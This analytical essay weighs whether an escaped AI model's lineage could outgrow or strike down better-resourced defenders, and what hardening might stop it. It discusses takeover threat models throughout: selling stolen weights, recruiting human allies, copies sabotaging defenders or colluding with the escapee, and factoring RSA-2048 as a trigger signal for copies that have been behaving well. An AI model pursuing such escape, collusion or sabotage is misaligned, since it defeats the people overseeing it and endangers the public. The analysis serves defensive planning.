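Herd's first strike requires a weapon that a hidden attacker can build and that defenders can't stop. Eli Tyre describes what such a weapon would have to be like in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) Tyre argues that whether a pivotal act is necessary depends on the technology that decides conflicts between powerful AIs. For one to be necessary, that technology would have to favor either attack over defense or intelligence over material resources, and somebody would have to be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

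To explain how a contest can favor intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150. How much intelligence matters depends on how many extra drones the less intelligent AI needs to make the fight even. If it needs 10 percent more, resources matter most and the defenders' numbers protect them. If it needs a thousand times more, a small, smart attacker can beat a large opponent.

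Nuclear weapons show why it matters how hard a weapon is to make. They strongly favor attack, but they require scarce uranium and complicated processing, so other countries have been able to keep most states from getting them. Tyre thinks a ban would have very little hope of working if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass.

Tyre expects such a technology to turn up because the attacker chooses the kind of attack. Defenders may be safe against nine kinds, but a clever attacker will use the tenth. For the same reason, the easiest route to catastrophe sets the catastrophic threshold. Even if defense is winning when AI first becomes good at science, Tyre also expects the next generation of AI to make new inventions possible within months, which can change which side is ahead.

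One of Tyre's readers pointed out that real wars don't go this way. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to overrun it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but success in that one area wasn't enough to win the war. Tyre was unsure how to answer. Perhaps such technologies look rare because aggressors usually want to capture things rather than destroy them, since Russia does have weapons that could annihilate Ukraine. History may also mostly record evenly matched conflicts, because lopsided ones end quickly or never start.

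The first of these answers is worrying, because an AI that doesn't need people might have no reason to hold back. But the reader's examples are still evidence against assuming that an unstoppable attack must exist. Tyre's point about new inventions can also favor the defenders. They have most of the AI scientists, so they will usually discover the next dangerous technology first and, with luck, prepare for it before an old lineage finds it. A newly escaped AI is harder to prepare for, because it leaves with roughly the same knowledge the defenders have.

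If every quick route is closed, Tyre expects a slower attempt. An AI might spend months or years beating the stock market or making better products, until it had more resources as well as more intelligence. This gives defenders much longer to notice.

### How much an escaped model is worth

The alignment researcher Mark Xu argues in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (2021) that most of an escaped AI's wealth may lie outside its servers and bank balance. Xu wrote the paper from interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. In their example, an AI called Alice, which cost a company called Alpha a trillion dollars to train, copies itself onto the internet. Alpha still has between 100 and a million times as many resources as Alice, so Xu thinks it is premature to assume that Alice wins by growing faster.

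But Alice's weights are the most valuable thing Alpha owns, and Alice could sell them to Alpha's competitor, Beta. Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a hedge fund knowing its trading strategies, and so takes perhaps 10 percent of the fund's value, regardless of the employee's own savings.

Xu estimates that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train. Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, and Beta expects to get between 10 and 50 percent of the market. Xu concludes that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The top figure seems to leave out the halving, which would reduce it to $750 billion.

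A commenter objected that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, because each company can undercut the other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu wasn't sure. In theory, perfect competition would push the price of software very low, because another copy costs almost nothing, but Xu had looked briefly for data and found none. The last row of the table shows what happens if competition removes 95 percent of the profits, a figure invented for illustration.

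| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a monopoly on Alice | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Profits left after competition halves them | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Beta's share (10 or 50 percent) | $50 billion | $750 billion |
| Beta's share if competition removes 95 percent | $5 billion | $75 billion |

Even the bottom row is a very large sum for a program on a rented server, so the objection greatly lowers the price but does not defeat the argument.

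Getting paid may be the harder part. Beta has to trust a fugitive AI, and once it has the weights it has little reason to keep paying. It might also run its new copy of Alice under strict controls, so that the sale gives Beta a product but gives the lineage little freedom. Xu mentions that customer loyalty, the law and distrust of rogue AI could all reduce Beta's market. But Xu also mentions that Beta might be in a country where export controls or other political issues had kept out Alpha's technology. A company or government that couldn't get such a model any other way might accept quite bad terms.

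Xu goes further and suggests that Alice's influence could match its market value. If investors realize that most economic output will eventually come from AI, the market for models like Alice will be worth a moderate share of the world's wealth, and so will the weights. The step from value to influence is doubtful, for the reasons just given. But the argument shows that a fresh escape may have far more bargaining power than its hardware alone would give it, and that this power could grow as AI becomes more important to the economy. An old lineage is in a worse position, because few people will pay much for last year's model if they can download something as good for free.

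### The alignment tax

In Xu's story, Alice also has the advantage of facing no alignment tax. For defenders, that tax includes waiting for human approval and may include leaving their most capable model unused because they don't trust it.

Xu says the tax would have to be very large for Alice to gain a substantial share of the world's resources. If defenders have a thousand times the lineage's resources and safety measures waste 90 percent of their effort, they still have a hundredfold lead, and the measures would have to waste 99.9 percent to make the sides equal. A tax on the defenders' rate of growth could do more damage over time because it would compound.

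Kokotajlo, replying to Xu, argued that the tax might be that large. Alpha still has its own copy of Alice, but the copy may share the escaped Alice's goals. It could refuse to help or quietly sabotage the search, and perhaps no amount of money would make it work properly for Alpha. In that case, Kokotajlo thinks the escaped Alice would probably win however many resources Alpha had. Even if Alpha could get its AI to work properly, doing so might slow the AI down, which could be fatal in direct competition.

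The lineage might also be able to raise the tax. Kokotajlo's examples are neutralizing key safety researchers and factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. He didn't explain the second example. Presumably the factors could serve as a signal to copies of Alice that had been behaving well while waiting for one, because testers who didn't know the factors couldn't fake it.

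This is a problem if every good defensive AI is a copy of the one that escaped, but less so if defenders can use other companies' models or older models they have reason to trust. If ten companies had unrelated AIs, a single flaw would be unlikely to compromise all of them, although models trained in similar ways could share flaws.

### Whether resources are the right thing to count

Donald Hobson, another commenter on Xu's essay, rejected the comparison of resources altogether. The comparison assumes that an agent has a definite quantity of resources, can increase them only by slow reinvestment, and can survive sabotage by anyone much poorer. Hobson thought this plainly untrue, since thieves can steal money and a company's factory can secretly start serving someone else. Self-replicating nanotechnology might take only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment. He also imagined an AI sending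 one carefully written message that makes military commanders fire their nuclear weapons where the AI wants, while believing it was their own idea.

The general point is sound, and it is why the margin depends on the threshold and not on the defenders' total wealth. Hobson's examples are less convincing, because an AI that could do all this would have to be far more skilled than anyone guarding against it. A newly escaped AI has no such advantage over copies of itself that still work for people, and those copies can warn the military to expect that kind of message.

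Kokotajlo added that the two sides don't need the same things to win. In an ordinary war both armies try to hold territory, but an escaped AI might win by causing a global catastrophe that destroyed everyone else's resources and left it on more equal terms. Law and ethics also restrict Alpha but not the lineage, though Kokotajlo granted that Alpha may find it easier to get a government to use force. The difference in aims seems to be the strongest of these points, because strategy-stealing, the idea that a majority can do whatever a minority can, offers little protection if the minority wins by destroying things that only the majority needs.

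### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) describes three cases of small forces beating much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within roughly two years had brought down the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor and ruled through him. Between 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against opponents with more cannons.

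The conquistadors had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better. Kokotajlo thinks they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, probably because they or their countrymen had attempted similar conquests before. He concludes that a small AI with modest advantages might take over the world in mildly favorable circumstances.

Matthew Barnett replied in a comment that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and by one account it killed 60 to 90 percent of the population within a few years. Barnett argued that a society that has lost most of its people and leaders hardly exists as a society. He added that Europeans failed to conquer much of Africa until the late 19th century, when they had quinine to treat malaria.

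Kokotajlo answered that even a 90 percent loss would have left the empires far larger than the forces attacking them, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. The two never settled how much an epidemic weakens a state, which matters because if disease was decisive, the lesson for AI is mainly about pathogens.

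The conquerors also had many local allies. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), describes a takeover as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. He adds in the discussion that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. Another participant pointed out that many peoples joined because they wanted help against a strong neighbor. The Spanish also left most local rulers and tax systems in place at first, so they didn't have to build a government.

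This part of the analogy applies fairly well to AI. An escaped AI could offer its services to a losing army, a criminal gang or a company that has fallen behind, and its helpers wouldn't need to know it was an escaped AI. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Defenders who send copies of an AI to hunt for the same AI should probably consider that the copies might join it.

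The analogy doesn't hold for surprise. The Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans, whereas defenders can study an escaped model for as long as they like if they have its weights. Defenders can also learn from earlier escapes, as the Incas might have done if they had known what Cortés did in Mexico. So the conquistadors are a better precedent for the first serious escape than for much later ones.

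The three successes show that a small force can win, but not how often such attempts succeed. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas without finding much, then starved or met some similar end. He noted that they hadn't found any comparable empires to attack.

### What would have to be true

A lineage could catch up by growing until it rivals the defenders, or it could strike while it is still small. Growing requires self-improvement that works with little hardware and that others can't soon match. Striking early requires a weapon of the kind Tyre describes. Either way, the lineage needs time in which nobody stops it. Evidence can bear on each of these conditions:

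1. **Small hardware is enough.** This looks more likely if AI agents with a few dozen chips can make research advances that rival those of large laboratories, and less likely if progress keeps following the amount of computing power.
2. The lineage keeps its advances to itself. If developers usually reproduce each other's discoveries within a few months, a hidden lineage probably can't stay ahead for long.
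3. At least one route to catastrophe favors attack or intelligence and is cheap or quiet to prepare. Safety researchers can look for such routes and test whether defenders with far more resources can close them.
4. The lineage can grow, trade or prepare an attack for long enough without defenders finding it and shutting it down. Real escapes and realistic tests would show how long that is.
5. The alignment tax, together with any reluctance to act, cancels most of the defenders' lead. Developers can measure part of this by comparing a model's defensive work with and without its safety restrictions, and by checking whether it reports a copy of itself that misbehaves.

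## The case for hardening the world against any attacker

An AI lineage that outgrows its pursuers still has to get past other defenses to cause a catastrophe. The hardening view is that people should strengthen those defenses directly. An air filter, for example, works equally well against pathogens from an escaped AI, a terrorist group or a natural outbreak, and it works even if nobody has found the lineage.

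Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was replying to the darker ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and aging by 2029.

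Consensus-1 is a much stronger opponent than an escaped lineage, since it has factories, robots and the trust of governments. Defenses that would only slow Consensus-1 down might stop an escaped lineage altogether.

### Disease, hacking and persuasion

In the scenario, Consensus-1 releases a dozen pathogens that spread quietly, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin thinks technologies already in development could make this much harder. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps would clean indoor air. Some sensors would warn people within hours of an infection, and others would sequence genetic material in the environment, including that of unknown viruses. New treatments would strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick warnings by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5, for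 a combined factor of 18.

An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. Dividing that by 18 gives about 0.8, so even measles would die out if the measures reached everyone. The table applies Buterin's factors to partial coverage, assuming that people mix evenly and that those missed by one measure are no more likely to be missed by another.

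| Coverage of each measure | Transmission falls by a factor of | New cases per case, if 15 without defenses | New cases per case, if 3 without defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.04 |

A disease as contagious as measles still spreads when hardening reaches 90 percent of people, while reaching half of them nearly stops one about as contagious as the first strain of Covid. Hardening therefore has to reach almost everybody to end an outbreak of the most contagious pathogens, although slowing the outbreak leaves more time to make a vaccine.

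Buterin sets aside mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules) and mosquito-sized killer drones. He says that neither would give the AI a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. A commenter on Kokotajlo's repost of the essay added that a clever AI could design a virus that gets through filters, make preparing for disasters look silly, and poison the drinking water on the same day. That plan suits an AI that already runs much of the economy, but a lineage in hiding would find most of it difficult.

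Buterin also doesn't promise that humans would win such a war, but he argues that an AI already in a powerful position has good reason not to attack if it would probably fail at least partly. That risk seems less likely to deter an escaped lineage, which has less to lose because people will delete it if they find it.

Buterin admits he is more optimistic about hacking than most security experts, many of whom think the best anyone can do is patch bugs quickly and threaten to retaliate. He expects software to end up strongly favoring defenders, because developers can search a program for bugs before releasing it. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will find plenty of flaws, but once developers have one too, they can run it on every new version. They can also use formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Buterin also cites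 falling bug rates in carefully written code, but his trendline is weak evidence because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool.

He accepts that two kinds of flaw will remain. Some arise because the programmers misunderstood what people wanted, and a proof can't catch a mistake in the specification. Others persist in products where security isn't critical, because customers would rather have more features. He thinks neither kind has to affect the systems that keep people alive. That may be hard to arrange, since a hospital may run its pharmacy and its gift shop on the same sort of computer.

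None of this hardening will happen if an AI persuades people that they don't need it. Buterin proposes a less uniform media landscape and personal AI that runs on its owner's device and works only for its owner. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI that is only slightly less capable than the persuader. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin doubts that everyone would adopt such tools in time, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers.

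Kokotajlo answered that in the scenario nobody has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable as the attacker. After an ordinary escape, somebody might have one, because the company that lost the model still has comparable ones. But Buterin's only evidence is small pilots, and it's unclear how much an AI adviser can protect people from being persuaded by a more capable AI.

### Who installs the defenses, and how late

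Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to do much of the work. If the strongest can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. This depends on three conditions:

- Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security.
- The leading AI can't hack everyone's defenses and switch them off at once.
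- It doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

These three conditions are doubtful in a world that Consensus-1 dominates. All three would probably hold on the day of an ordinary escape, and the lineage would have to overturn at least one.

Buterin wants more defenses that "armor the sheep", making potential targets harder to attack, and fewer that hunt down attackers. Hunting every possible threat requires universal surveillance, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that protecting targets is better where it's possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. The two approaches work well together against escaped AIs, because hardened targets are protected even from lineages nobody has found, while pursuit keeps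 lineages from gathering the resources to overcome those defenses.

Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagreed, as an earlier section described, about whether aligned AI could afford to be six months behind. It helps to compare three lengths of time. Suppose the attacker needs *T* months to prepare an attack, and the defenders start *L* months later and need *D* months to install a defense. The defense is ready in time if

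*L* + *D* < *T*

If a takeover needs five years of factory-building and the defense takes three years to install, a six-month lag does no harm, because 6 + 36 months is less than 60. If the attack is a pathogen that takes a year to prepare, the defenders are two years too late even with no lag. So six months decides the outcome only when the installation time *D* and the attack time *T* are already close. Davidson makes a good point that physical infrastructure takes years, which slows takeovers that need factories, but this also slows defenders, who have a great many buildings to fit with filters.

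Kokotajlo fears that a more capable AI would come up with an attack nobody expected. Defenders would then start building the right defense too late. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had aligned AI, but he expects that aligning its AI would set a careful company back by more than that. Davidson, by contrast, sees a reason to keep AI development spread across more than one project, because if even one company solved alignment, it could protect the world from the others' mistakes.

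In most escapes, the defenders would have models at least as capable as the escaped one. A newly escaped model starts level with its developer's own models, and an older lineage of escaped models usually starts behind them. The defenders would fall behind mainly if they didn't trust their best models enough to use them.

People could still fail to build the defenses. Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Buterin's essay when he commented, noted that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses against the next outbreak. This is a serious problem for air filters and disease sensors, which somebody has to pay for before anything goes wrong. It is less of a problem for software, because companies suffer break-ins all the time and already pay people to look for flaws.

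### When attack is cheaper than defense

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel each dollar an attacker spends. Defenders with a thousand times the lineage's resources can easily afford to cancel its attacks if that takes ten dollars per dollar of attack, but not if it takes ten thousand.

The balance differs between domains partly because some defenses spread more easily than others. A programmer can write a patch once and copy it to a million machines almost for free, whereas a factory has to make every dose of a vaccine. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that even an excellent protein-prediction AI might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They also cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's review of military technologies, which found that some, such as missiles,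 probably favor the attacker as both sides spend more, while others don't.

Economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that people worry too much about shifts in the balance between attack and defense. Computing has become vastly cheaper since the 1970s, and criminals now carry phones more powerful than the computers governments once used, yet hackers haven't overwhelmed the internet. War deaths relative to population show no clear trend over centuries, despite new weapons. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to change the balance has to explain why it will differ from earlier technologies.

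In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve system give a reason to distrust this kind of evidence, though they weren't replying to Tabarrok. They argue that most recorded cyberattacks come from criminals who want money and avoid targets whose collapse would bring heavy retaliation. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible may cause no incidents before its major attack. A long period without serious incidents is therefore very weak evidence about such an attacker, and a lineage with hostile goals could easily be one.

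Kokotajlo goes further and thinks offense generally beats defense where AI is concerned, but he gives no detailed argument for this in that discussion. Tabarrok seems right that a new technology usually helps both sides, but he is describing an average over many conflicts, and the catastrophic threshold depends on the easiest route to a catastrophe. One route could become much easier while the average stayed the same. Computer security has also stayed in balance partly because defenders kept working at it, which is a reason to keep hardening.

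### One open route

According to the "single domain theorem" from the case for stronger defenders, the whole defense fails if offense wins in one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is true almost by definition, so the theorem's importance depends on how often winning in one domain is enough.

An attack usually has several steps, and defenders can stop it at any of them. For example, an attacker who wants to cause a pandemic needs a design, a laboratory or a human accomplice, a way to release the pathogen, and enough time before anybody notices. If defenders had an independent 50 percent chance of denying the attacker each of these four things, the attack would succeed about 6 percent of the time. An attacker who could try ten such separate routes would have about a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

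Closing nine of those routes would bring the risk back down to 6 percent, so hardening most domains can help a great deal even if one stays open. It helps very little if the remaining route has no working defenses and the attacker knows it. The claim is therefore a good reason to pay attention to neglected domains, but not to give up on hardening the others.

Both assumptions in the arithmetic can fail. If one AI system runs all four layers of defense, the attacker may need to fool it only once. But a failed attempt may reveal where the lineage is, and then the lineage won't get ten tries.

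### What defenders need permission to do

Defenders also have to stay within the law, and some of the most effective defenses need unusual permissions. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that an AI that protects networks might need direct access to sensitive systems and the authority to act without asking a human, and that an AI that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. Governments could grant these powers, but doing so would create other dangers.

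Hardening avoids much of the legal problem, because nobody needs a warrant to patch their own server or filter the air in their own house. But usually only the owner can do it, so hardening depends on getting millions of owners to act. A defensive AI that finds a flaw in a stranger's software has to report it and wait for a fix, while an escaped lineage that finds the same flaw can use it immediately.

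### A head start for the largest developers

Whether the owners have time to act depends on who discovers a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues argue that it will usually be the companies that spend the most on computing. In their model, a developer's investment *i* determines the performance *p* of its AI:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ is the amount of computation that the money buys, and *f*ₐ is the performance that the computation produces. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. As a result, any given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach (the paper's "access effect"), and everyone gets more performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). The richest developers therefore get a dangerous capability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By then the richest developers have more capable AI,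 which they can use for defense.

Their figures give a rough estimate of the head start. The computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given accuracy in recognizing images halved every nine months. Together, these trends made a given level of performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year. (The price of one such system fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year.) At a 3.6-fold drop in cost per year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's current model after 1.8 years, and one with a thousandth would need 5.4 years. Other kinds of AI may improve at different rates.

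But this is the time it takes to train a model from scratch. An escaped lineage doesn't have to wait, because it already has the leader's model. Defenders' head start against it is only the time the developer spent using the model for defense before the escape. Developers therefore have good reason to start using a new model for defense early, and to guard it especially closely while they do.

The head start can also shrink for other reasons. Developers may not notice what their model can do. Some dangerous capabilities may first appear in small specialized models. An early version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, a language model of the same period. If performance approaches a ceiling, smaller developers catch up, and the leaders' remaining advantage is running more copies. Pilz and colleagues add that companies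 may not build defenses unless governments pay for them.

### Watching for attacks or removing the target

Nagaraj and Lee model attacks on the financial system to study what defenders should invest in when attackers keep improving. They distinguish detection from structural prevention. Defenders have to keep renewing detection because better attackers learn to evade it, whereas structural prevention removes the target permanently. For example, a bank could make it impossible for its AI agents to send large irreversible payments on their own.

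Suppose attackers' capability grows at a rate *g* and detection has to keep pace. If defenders discount future costs at a rate *r*, the total cost of detection in today's money is

cost of detection = first year's cost ÷ (*r* − *g*)

With a first-year cost of $1 million and a discount rate of 10 percent, the total is $10 million if attackers don't improve, $20 million if they improve by 5 percent a year, and $100 million at 9 percent. Removing the target costs the same in all three cases and works against every future attacker, so structural prevention becomes relatively cheaper the faster attackers improve. Nagaraj and Lee caution that detection and prevention aren't interchangeable, because in their model detection limits reversible harm and only prevention affects irreversible harm.

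Most hardening is partial, though. An air filter makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out, so defenders have to keep adding protection. If better attackers also keep finding new things to attack, the cost of partial hardening rises along with the cost of detection, and the ratio between the two levels off instead of continuing to grow in hardening's favor. To do better, defenders have to stop new weak points from appearing, for instance by not connecting dangerous laboratory equipment to the internet.

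The parameters are illustrative, and the formula assumes a constant price of detection, which is a large gap for the question of escapes. If defensive AI made detection cheaper by a rate *d* each year, the divisor would become *r* + *d* − *g*, and the cost would stay moderate as long as *d* kept up with *g*. The formula also works only when *g* is below *r*, and AI has been improving much faster than any ordinary discount rate. The pessimism about detection therefore depends on leaving out improvements in the defenders' own AI. The case for removing targets is stronger because it holds whether or not defensive AI keeps up.

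### Project Glasswing

In 2026, Anthropic tried something close to the plan of Pilz and colleagues. It considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because of the model's hacking ability. On April 7 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to the model so they could find flaws in important software. By May 22, according to Anthropic, these partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Outsiders can't count how many of those the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own products without announcing it.

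The public figures cover open-source software, which anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this software separately. The table combines Anthropic's November dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) with the May figures, some of which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
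|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the backlog grew. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent maintainers about 149 reports a week, and they patched about 23 a week. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers fixed, not the thousands still waiting.

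Critics give an even lower number of fixes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217, only 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while its dashboard counts 629 for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number seems the better measure of repairs, though a patch protects only the users who install it.

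Most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates, so dividing 629 by that total doesn't show that 98 percent of the flaws remain open. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94 percent. Maintainers can be harder to convince. By November, the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. It rejected 19 as not being security flaws, and the other six were minor.

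Checking and fixing software flaws is now slower than finding them. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is short of people to check what its models find. Repairs are much faster when the code's owner makes them. Companies using one of Anthropic's public models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. KIberblick's publisher, which runs a small scanner, checks every finding before reporting it and says that projects have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it has reported. Better bug-finding will therefore do little for open-source software unless AI also takes over more of the checking and repair.

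It is less clear whether Anthropic's partners had a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic released too little data to judge. If he is right, attackers could have been finding many of the same flaws all along. There is little sign that criminals have used them so far. VulnCheck, which sells data about security flaws, knew of attacks on only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. But an escaped copy of Mythos could search for the unpatched flaws itself.

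### When everyone relies on the same locks

Cryptography is harder to repair than a browser because the same few methods protect banks, phones and government networks worldwide. Large quantum computers could break much of the cryptography now in use, so organizations have been moving to newer methods. Many of these rely on the fact that certain points are very hard to find in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

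Suppose an AI found a much faster way to solve lattice problems while that move was still under way. If Pilz and colleagues are right, the AI would probably belong to a leading developer, which could warn everyone before attackers made the same discovery. The timing would be fairly good, since a standard is easier to change before everyone has adopted it. If the attack needed a powerful quantum computer, a lineage on rented servers couldn't carry it out.

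It would be worse if the AI found a weakness in cryptography people already rely on, and an ordinary computer could exploit it. The developer could tell governments and keep the details secret while organizations switched to other cryptography. Secrecy might keep the weakness from criminals for a while, but not from an escaped model that could rediscover it. The defense against that model would be to replace the vulnerable cryptography before the model escaped.

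## Whether a smaller self-improving system can overtake a larger one

Robin Hanson summed up the catch-up view as the claim that a faster-growing system eventually wins. This is arithmetically correct, but "eventually" can mean ten years or two hundred. The claim also doesn't explain why the smaller system would grow faster.

### Steady growth

If both sides grow by a fixed percentage each year, the time until they are equal is

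time to parity = ln(gap) ÷ (follower's growth rate − leader's growth rate)

The gap is how many times larger the leader is at the start, and ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rates are continuous, so a system that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Xu's comparison with a hedge fund employee supplies some numbers to try this on. The employee leaves a trillion-dollar fund with $100 million, so the gap is 10,000. Xu supposes that unethical methods give the employee a "2x higher yearly growth rate" and concludes that the two fortunes would be similar after 13 years. That is right if the employee's money doubles every year relative to the fund's, since 9.21 ÷ 0.69 is about 13. A commenter took the phrase to mean ordinary investment returns. If the employee earns 10 percent a year and the fund earns 5 percent, the wait is about 198 years. (The commenter's answer was 189,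 apparently from treating the employee's relative gain as 5 percent a year, when 1.10 ÷ 1.05 gives only 4.8 percent.)

The initial size gap affects the catch-up time less than the difference in growth rates does. Raising the gap from 10,000-fold to a million-fold adds less than seven years to the 13, whereas halving the difference in growth rates doubles the catch-up time. Starting tiny therefore gives others little protection from a lineage that really can grow faster.

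The same commenter noted that investment firms can grow much faster than their returns by persuading people to give them money to manage, as BlackRock did. A lineage might likewise grow by breaking into other people's computers or selling its weights to a rival company. This growth can be very quick at first, but it should slow as the lineage runs out of easy targets and willing buyers.

### Growth that feeds on itself

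A constant growth rate leaves out the main attraction of the catch-up view, which is that each improvement helps to produce the next. A simple equation puts it back:

dx/dt = *k*·*x*^*p*

Here *x* is the size of a system, dx/dt is how fast it is growing, *k* is how well it turns size into growth, and *p* is how strongly its growth depends on its size. When *p* is 1, the system grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When *p* is above 1, the percentage rate rises as the system grows, and *x* reaches infinity in a finite time, though a real system would run out of something it needs first. When *p* is below 1, the percentage rate falls as the system grows.

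Dividing the growth rate, *k*·*x*^*p*, by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *k*·*x*^(*p*−1). When *p* is above 1 and both systems have the same *k*, the larger system has the higher percentage rate. A follower therefore closes the gap only if its *k* is more than gap^(*p*−1) times the leader's, where the gap is the leader's size divided by the follower's. The table shows a leader that starts 1,000 times larger and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year.

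| *p* | Gap after one year, with equal *k* | How much larger the follower's *k* must be to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | Any advantage is enough eventually |
| 1 | 1,000 | Any advantage is enough eventually |
| 1.1 | 1,700 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 3,900 | 32 times |

Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't favor the follower, and if it is strong enough to cause an explosion, it favors the leader. In the last row, the leader's explosion comes after two years, and the follower's would come after 63.

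When self-improvement is weak, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. With *p* = 0.5, *k* = 1 for both systems and starting sizes of 1,000 and 1, the leader is only about 2.6 times larger after 100 units of time. The ratio approaches 1, but the follower never gets ahead. A lineage that has to hide probably won't match the leader's *k*, and if its *k* is half the leader's, its size approaches a quarter of the leader's.

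Vitalik Buterin made the same point without equations in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if they grow faster than exponentially, a small lead becomes a larger one. He thought the worst case was a step function, in which somebody discovers a "magic leap" such as nanotechnology or a way to get a hundred times more computing power. Whoever finds it first can use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

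The smaller system's best chance of overtaking is a sudden leap, because that could come from one lucky idea. If the chance of finding the idea is proportional to research effort, a system doing a thousandth of the world's AI research would find it first about once in a thousand times. Its odds improve if large research programs duplicate work. If a thousand times the effort only makes the search 32 times faster (the square root of a thousand), the smaller system would be first about 3 percent of the time. That is uncomfortably high for a disaster, but it doesn't support the claim that faster growth makes the smaller system's victory inevitable.

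### A small share of the chips

A system can be smaller than another in skill or in computing power. An AI that has just escaped matches its developer in skill, but it may have a thousandth of the developer's computing power, or much less. Good ideas can narrow a gap in skill, but the AI would still need more chips to close the gap in computing power.

AI research uses chips to run the AI researchers, carry out experiments and train the finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models.

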